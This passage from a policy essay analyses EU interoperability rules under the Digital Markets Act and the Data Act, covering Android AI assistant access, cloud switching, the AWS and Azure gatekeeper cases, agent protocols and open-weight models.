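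In April 2026, the Commission decided against extending the messaging duty to social networks. The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament* (2026) calls the step "too early", partly because an outside contractor's study had found that connecting social networks was technically more complex than connecting messaging services, and that people and businesses showed limited demand for it. The messaging duty had also not applied for long enough for the Commission to draw firm lessons. MLex's *Social media platform interoperability not a priority for users, EU study says* (2026) reports that the study also identified a risk that connecting social networks could further strengthen the largest ones.

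The finding on complexity seems to contradict the suggestion by Doctorow, Brown and EFF in 2022 that interoperability might be more feasible for social networks in the short term. The two may refer to different kinds of interoperability. Letting people follow public posts from another service is level 2a on Brown's scale and needs no encryption. Letting them comment, share privately and see the same conversation across Facebook and TikTok is closer to level 4b, and those two services work very differently. The Commission could have considered a duty limited to public posts, which would have addressed much of the technical objection but not the finding about demand.

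That finding deserves some weight, although people may not ask for a connection they have never seen working. Writing for EFF, Gullo (2026) criticised the decision in *European Commission Chooses to Keep EU Users Locked Up*, arguing that interoperability would let people move to a network with better privacy and keep in touch with friends elsewhere. The Commission's other reason is awkward because it makes social networks wait for results from messaging, where the encryption is harder and the main gatekeeper leaves the connection off by default. The next review is due in 2029.

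### Opening Android to other assistants

Article 7 covers messages between people, so it does not help a company that wants to offer a chatbot inside WhatsApp. When Meta banned rival AI assistants from WhatsApp, the Commission used ordinary competition law instead. It opened an investigation in December 2025, and in June 2026 it ordered Meta to restore the assistants' access, according to ABC News' *EU orders Meta to restore WhatsApp access for rival AI chatbots* (2026). MLex's *Meta's interim order over AI assistants published by EU Commission* adds that Meta had replaced the ban with fees, and that the order can last up to three years while the investigation continues. The order took six months, much less time than the antitrust cases Brown criticised, but the Commission only had to restore access that Meta had already built.

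Assistants on phones need access that Google has mostly kept for its own assistant, Gemini. About 60% of European mobile users have an Android device. Article 6(7) has applied to Google since March 2024, and Google set up a process for outside developers to request access. By 18 March 2026, Google had received 57 public requests and, according to the Commission's staff document, had released no solutions in response. Apple had released solutions for 22 requests and Microsoft for seven.

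The European Commission therefore issued a specification decision, which spells out how a gatekeeper must meet a particular duty. The Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings* lists 11 features that Google must open free of charge, including on Android phones from other manufacturers.

| What the assistant needs | What Google must open | Can Google require certification? |
|---|---|---|
| A way for the user to call it | A long press on the home button | No |
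| | A wake word like "Hey Google", even with the screen off | No |
| Knowledge of what the user is doing | Data that apps store on the phone and agree to share | Yes |
| | Suggestions based on screen contents, location and other context | Yes |
| | Live input and output from the microphone, camera, screen and speakers | No |
| The ability to act | Tasks that apps make available, such as sending a message | Yes |
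| | Control of other apps in a separate virtual window | Yes |
| | Phone settings, such as brightness or Bluetooth | Yes |
| Computing resources | AI models already on the phone, including Gemini Nano | No |
| | The means to install and run the assistant's own models on the phone | No |
| | Permission to keep working in the background | No |

With these features, an assistant from another company could open a shopping list, find the items in a supermarket's app and order them while the user did something else. Google must include the changes in Android 18, by 1 August 2027 at the latest. It has another year to let several assistants listen for their own wake words at the same time. The decision is binding, but the European Commission's *Commission provides guidance to Google for AI interoperability on Android* (2026) explains that specification proceedings do not lead to fines, which require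 separate proceedings for non-compliance.

### Is certification permission by another name?

An assistant connecting to Android is an example of vertical interoperability. But one that replaces Gemini also resembles a replacement browser, which Brown puts at level 4a and calls horizontal. This comparison follows from his definition, though he does not make it in the works discussed here. His footnote about treating the scale as several dimensions is more useful in this case, because it separates what an outside service can do from whether it needs permission. The decision would let assistants do a great deal, but they may need a certificate for five features.

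Those five include everything under "the ability to act", so an uncertified assistant could respond to its wake word and answer questions but could not book a taxi through another app. Google must publish draft conditions by 1 February 2027 and final ones by 1 May, when applications open. Each assessment must finish within four weeks. The conditions must be objective and non-discriminatory, and can cover only privacy, security and device integrity, not commercial terms.

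This binds Google more tightly than level 0 would, but falls short of level 1's open access. Google writes the conditions, and the Commission says that independent third parties will certify apps "along with Google", without saying who prevails if they disagree. If Google can block an app that the independent certifier has approved, much of the need for its permission, which Brown wanted to remove, will remain. Otherwise, the scheme is nearer to Open Banking, except that a competitor drafts the rules instead of a public authority. In either case, someone who writes an assistant for their own phone may need a company's approval to use the phone's most valuable functions.

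### Security, innovation and the court case

Gatekeepers and their allies told the Commission during its review that Article 6(7) was too broad, costly to comply with and bad for innovation, security and privacy. They also said regulators overestimated demand. The requests to Google and Apple are evidence of demand from developers, but they do not show how many phone owners want a different assistant.

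The security concern is more serious than it was for messaging, because these assistants can read a screen and operate other apps. The Commission replies that users must consent, that data protection and cybersecurity law still applies, and that certification protects the most sensitive features. A familiar problem is that the user's consent does not cover the people who message them. In one of the Commission's own examples, a user's partner asks for a flight number in a message and the assistant finds it, but the partner has not agreed to let the assistant's maker process that message. Gemini already offers something similar, so the problem predates the decision, but the decision increases the number of companies that could be involved.

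Critics can argue that the decision discourages innovation, because Google must share any new functionality of the 11 features as soon as its own services can use it. Google would pay for the improvement and get no head start, which is the free-riding problem that Frontier Economics described for connected devices. The Commission wants companies to compete on the quality of their assistants instead of on access to the phone. Google can still compete with its cloud-based Gemini models, which the decision does not require it to share. A practical weakness is that only the general duty in Article 6(7) covers features outside the list, so Google has some incentive to put its best ideas into those features.

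Alphabet, Google's parent company, has challenged the decision at the EU's General Court in case T-639/26. Apple did the same after the Commission issued two specification decisions against it in March 2025. One of them required Apple to open nine iPhone features to other firms' connected devices. Apple had opened several of the nine by December 2025, while its appeals were still pending.

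## Can interoperability reduce concentration in cloud computing and foundation models?

A company that wins access to Android for its AI assistant still needs a foundation model, which is a large AI model trained on broad data and able to support many products. It also needs data centres to run the model, and it often rents both from much larger firms. Brown discussed this dependence in 2023, in his interview with the Konrad-Adenauer-Stiftung and in a paper for the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI.

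### Brown on cloud and AI

In the interview, Brown said that Microsoft and Amazon, and to a lesser extent Google, already had commanding positions in cloud computing and were also developing AI. He said AI companies would depend on cloud capacity, so weak competition in the cloud would harm competition in AI.

Brown gave the example of a bank that uses another company's model to help assess mortgage applications. The bank answers to the applicant, but if the model is biased, its developer is in the best position to fix it. The bank may be too small to make the developer act. Cloud providers already told small customers to accept the standard contract or go elsewhere, and he expected AI companies to do the same unless regulators stepped in.

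Brown (2023), in *Allocating accountability in AI supply chains*, explains why few companies can build the largest models. Training them takes a lot of capital and brings high returns to scale, meaning that output grows faster than the resources a firm puts in. It may also require proprietary data and computing power that only a handful of firms have. Brown based this on a rapid review of others' research. He described a "potentially concentrated market" but did not measure concentration.

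Brown told his interviewer he wouldn't be surprised if the Commission added generative AI to the DMA's core platform services within a few years. Until then, it might use its powers over cloud computing. He did not propose a specific interoperability duty for AI models.

Adding a category is difficult because the European Parliament and the Council would have to amend the Act. The existing list includes virtual assistants, which might cover a chatbot that books taxis or controls other apps. But that category is a poor fit for a model that businesses use through an API, like the one the bank in Brown's example would buy. So far the Commission has taken the other route he suggested and started with the cloud.

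### Why cloud customers stay

A company that builds its software around one provider's database or security tools must rewrite parts of that software to switch providers. The provider may also charge a fee for transferring data out. Licences can add to the cost, for instance when Microsoft charges more for running its server software on a competitor's cloud. In July 2025 the CMA found that fewer than 1% of UK cloud customers switched provider each year. It concluded that these barriers were harming competition, though some customers no doubt stayed because they were satisfied.

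Suppose a company pays €100,000 a month for cloud services and a rival offers the same for €80,000. Licences would cost €5,000 a month more on the rival's cloud, so the company would save €15,000. To move, it must spend €40,000 on transferring data, €240,000 on rewriting software and €80,000 on a month of paying both providers. (All the figures are invented.)

| Situation | One-off cost of moving | Monthly saving | Months to recover the cost |
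|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation | €360,000 | €15,000 | 24 |
| No transfer fee | €320,000 | €15,000 | About 21 |
| No extra licence cost either | €320,000 | €20,000 | 16 |
| Half the rewriting as well | €200,000 | €20,000 | 10 |

In this example, abolishing the transfer fee saves the company only three months. Common interfaces would help more but are much harder for a regulator to bring about.

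### From voluntary codes to the Data Act

The EU first left cloud switching to the industry. A 2018 regulation required the Commission to encourage codes of conduct, and a group called SWIPO (Switching Cloud Providers and Porting Data) produced them in 2020. The codes were voluntary and mostly covered what providers should tell customers about moving their data. One of Brown's interviewees had seen companies stall the talks over these codes. EU legislators later made switching duties compulsory, citing the limited effect of self-regulation.

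Those duties are in the Data Act, which has applied since 12 September 2025 and covers cloud providers in general, not just gatekeepers. A provider can require no more than two months' notice from a customer who wants to leave. It must then normally complete the move within 30 days, or within seven months if it can show that 30 days is technically unfeasible. Providers may currently charge for switching only what it costs them, and from 12 January 2027 they may not charge at all.

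The ban on charges does not cover penalties for ending a fixed contract early. Providers can also recover the cost of transferring data between two clouds that a customer uses at the same time. A company that keeps its records with Amazon while running an AI model elsewhere may therefore still pay to move data, although one that leaves Amazon altogether will not.

The Data Act is weaker on interfaces. A provider of basic computing and storage must take reasonable steps to help the customer get equivalent results from the new service. Providers of more specialised services must offer open interfaces free of charge. But neither kind of provider has to develop new technology or disclose trade secrets, so the customer in the example could still have to do much of the rewriting.

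### The cases against Amazon and Microsoft

The European Commission announced three investigations into cloud computing on 18 November 2025 (*Commission launches market investigations on cloud computing services*, 2025). Two concern whether Amazon Web Services (AWS) and Microsoft Azure should be designated as gatekeepers even though neither meets the DMA's numerical thresholds. Those thresholds include the number of monthly users, which suits a social network better than a service sold to companies.

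In June 2026 the Commission reached the preliminary view that both should be. The European Commission's *Commission reaches preliminary position that Amazon's and Microsoft's market leading cloud services* (2026) describes entrenched customer bases, high switching costs, and investment and capacity that seem to have significantly outpaced competitors'. It also calls the two firms' AI tools and partnerships a decisive factor when customers choose a cloud provider. AI is increasing demand for cloud services, and AWS and Azure appear to capture much of the increase.

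This partly supports Brown's argument. He feared that power in the cloud would carry over into AI, whereas the Commission found that AI was strengthening the leading cloud firms. Both could be true, since a customer whose data is on Azure has a reason to use the models Azure offers, and a customer that wants those models has a reason to move its data there. The findings are preliminary, and the cloud firms have a right to contest them.

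Stan (2026), in *EU set to name AWS and Azure DMA gatekeepers in November*, relayed a Bloomberg report that the Commission planned to decide that month but that the date could slip. It evidently did, since Pritchard (2026), in *EU Set to Name AWS and Azure Gatekeepers Under the DMA*, wrote on 6 December that two unnamed sources had told Reuters to expect the designations, but that the Commission had not confirmed them.

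After designation, the companies would have six months to comply. Stan lists duties to work with rival services, let customers move their data and avoid favouring their own products. Companies that breach these duties could be fined up to 10% of their global sales, or up to 20% for repeated breaches.

Designation under the DMA would not automatically make Amazon connect its cloud to a competitor's, because neither Article 6(7), which the Commission used to open Android, nor Article 7, on messaging, covers cloud services. After a market investigation, the Commission can use secondary legislation to extend an existing DMA duty to another core platform service. The third investigation, into whether the DMA's current duties deal effectively with unfair practices in the cloud, could therefore matter more for interoperability than the designations.

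AWS argues that the Data Act already regulates the cloud and that more rules could deter investment in Europe. The Act does cover switching charges, which will end in January whether or not the Commission designates any provider. But it has no specific rule on Microsoft's licence prices or on a cloud provider that favours its own AI tools.

### Which costs can interoperability lower?

Brown's central argument is weaker for foundation models than for social networks. People join Facebook because their friends are there, but they gain little directly when a friend uses the same chatbot. A large service may have some advantage because its developer can learn from more users' conversations, but it has no contact list that a regulator could require it to open to competitors.

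The cost of chips, training and skilled staff is the main protection large developers have from competition. Suppose a model costs €1 billion to train. A developer with 100 million customers would spend €10 per customer on training, while a newcomer with 10 million would spend €100. If interoperability made switching easier and helped the newcomer reach 20 million customers, its cost would fall to €50 per customer, but it would still have to raise the €1 billion first.

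Switching costs between models are already fairly low for businesses that use them through an API. Many developers have copied the format of OpenAI's API, so a customer can sometimes try another model by changing little more than a web address, an access key and the model's name. The new model accepts the same messages, which is syntactic interoperability, but it may respond to them differently, so the bank in Brown's example would have to test its mortgage system again. If the bank had paid to train a closed model further on its own cases, it could take those cases, but not the adapted model, to another developer.

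Individuals face a smaller version of the same problem. ChatGPT users can download their conversations, but another assistant may not be able to use the file to keep track of their preferences and projects. A common format for chat history would help and would be far easier to agree on than a standard for social networks, because only one user's data has to move.

### Protocols for tools and agents

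Users find it harder to switch AI assistants once they have connected one to a calendar, a company database and other tools. Anthropic released the Model Context Protocol (MCP) in November 2024 to standardise these connections. The owner of a database runs a program called an MCP server, which lists the data and actions available to assistants. Any assistant that supports MCP can then use the database without custom code.

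A shared protocol saves more work as the number of products grows. Connecting five assistants to 20 tools separately would take 100 connectors, one for each pair. With a shared protocol, each product needs to support it only once, for a total of 25 implementations. OpenAI and Google both adopted Anthropic's Model Context Protocol (MCP), although they compete with Anthropic.

Google introduced a companion protocol, Agent2Agent (A2A), in April 2025. It lets AI agents from different companies learn what each other can do and hand tasks to one another. MCP mainly supports vertical interoperability, since it connects an assistant to a complementary tool, while A2A can also connect agents that compete. Brown did not classify either protocol in the works discussed here. The Linux Foundation, a non-profit, now hosts both, so neither Anthropic nor Google can change its protocol as freely as a company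 can change its own API.

Competitors agreed on these protocols without a legal duty to do so, which counts against the view that dominant firms will always refuse to connect. But the firms were competing to make their assistants useful, and none had to give up a captive network. The protocols also don't require anyone to give a particular assistant access. In 2025 Salesforce changed the terms of Slack, its workplace messaging service, to stop other companies from copying messages in bulk for their own AI search tools. Such access is still at level 0 on Brown's scale, the level at which the platform can withdraw its permission.

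Samuele Marro and Philip Torr argue in *LLM Agents Are the Antidote to Walled Gardens* (2025) that AI agents will make permission less important for interoperability. An agent can translate between data formats and operate a website designed for people, so it can connect two services even if neither has built an interface for the other. They expect this to make interoperability much cheaper and effectively unavoidable, but they warn of new security risks and badly built connections that will be hard to maintain.

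Mint did something similar when it copied customers' records from banks' web pages. AI agents can do this on many more sites and reduce the engineering work. But "unavoidable" is too strong, because a platform can block agents or sue their makers. In November 2025, Amazon sued the AI company Perplexity over an agent that shopped through customers' Amazon accounts. If platforms win such cases, users will need a legal right of access as well as a capable agent, so the duties Brown wants would still be necessary.

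### Open-weight models

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. It goes further than a compatible API because the customer can keep the model itself. Several hosting companies can offer the same model and compete on price. If one closes or changes its terms, the bank can move its adapted version to another. The original developer cannot withdraw a copy the bank already has.

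Open-weight models also spare newcomers most of the cost of training, which interoperability cannot do. The strongest open-weight models, many of them released by Chinese companies such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, usually trail the best closed models by some months. That lag matters little for sorting mortgage applications, but it matters more for a company trying to sell the most capable assistant.

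Developers release open-weight models by choice and can attach conditions or stop releasing them. Meta's licence for Llama 4, for example, withheld rights to its multimodal models from companies based in the EU. Large open-weight models also need powerful chips, which many customers rent from Amazon, Microsoft or Google. A customer can therefore stop depending on a model developer but still depend on a cloud provider. Releasing these models also creates a safety risk, because a developer cannot recall a dangerous model or monitor its use once people have downloaded it.

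### Google's search data

The DMA also requires Google to share data on which search results people find useful. Newcomers cannot easily produce this data because Google gathers it from an enormous number of searches. Under a second decision, issued on the same day as the Android one, Google must share it with eligible search providers from January 2027. Chatbots need to search the web to answer questions about current events, and the European Commission specified that those with search functions are eligible. It also set a formula for the price of the data.

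Google must share the same data that it uses to improve its own search service, after anonymising it. Anonymising protects privacy but can make the data less useful, because the unusual searches that small search engines rarely see are also more likely to identify someone. Before giving data to a company, Google may assess whether doing so would pose serious security or data protection risks. This gives Google some power over its competitors, as certification does on Android.

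This is data sharing rather than interoperability in the strict sense, since the two search services do not have to work together. It could make a rival's chatbot better at finding web pages, but the rival still has to pay for the underlying model.

### Should model providers have wider duties?

In a 2023 Brookings Institution paper, *Market concentration implications of foundation models*, Jai Vipra and Anton Korinek argued that the market for the most capable models tends towards natural monopoly, in which one firm can serve everyone more cheaply than several. They wanted competition authorities to stop a leading developer from extending its power into the products that others build on its model, and regulators to set standards that include non-discrimination and interoperability. The Open Markets Institute, a US anti-monopoly group, also favours stronger openness duties. So does Luca Belli,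 who directs the centre at FGV where Brown is a visiting professor.

Geoffrey Manne and Dirk Auer of the International Center for Law & Economics (ICLE), which is generally sceptical of market regulation, concluded in *From Data Myths to Data Reality* (2024) that regulators had overestimated the advantage of holding data and should be slow to intervene in AI. They pointed out that OpenAI took the lead in chatbots even though Google and Meta had far more user data. CERRE has likewise pointed to falling barriers to entry.

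OpenAI's success is good evidence that a newcomer can overtake firms with more data, but weaker evidence that it can overtake firms with more computing power, because Microsoft supplied OpenAI with billions of dollars and extensive cloud capacity. The case for waiting is therefore stronger for models, where the leaders have changed and compatible APIs already exist, than for the cloud, where AWS and Azure have led for years.

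Non-discrimination rules would address Brown's worry about small customers more directly than interoperability would. In June 2025 the coding company Windsurf said Anthropic had cut most of its direct access to Claude models at short notice, amid reports that OpenAI would buy Windsurf. Anthropic also sold its own coding assistant. Windsurf was technically able to connect to Claude, but it had no right to continued access. A rule against discrimination might have helped, although Anthropic also said it was short of computing capacity, and a regulator would have had to determine whether that was the real reason.
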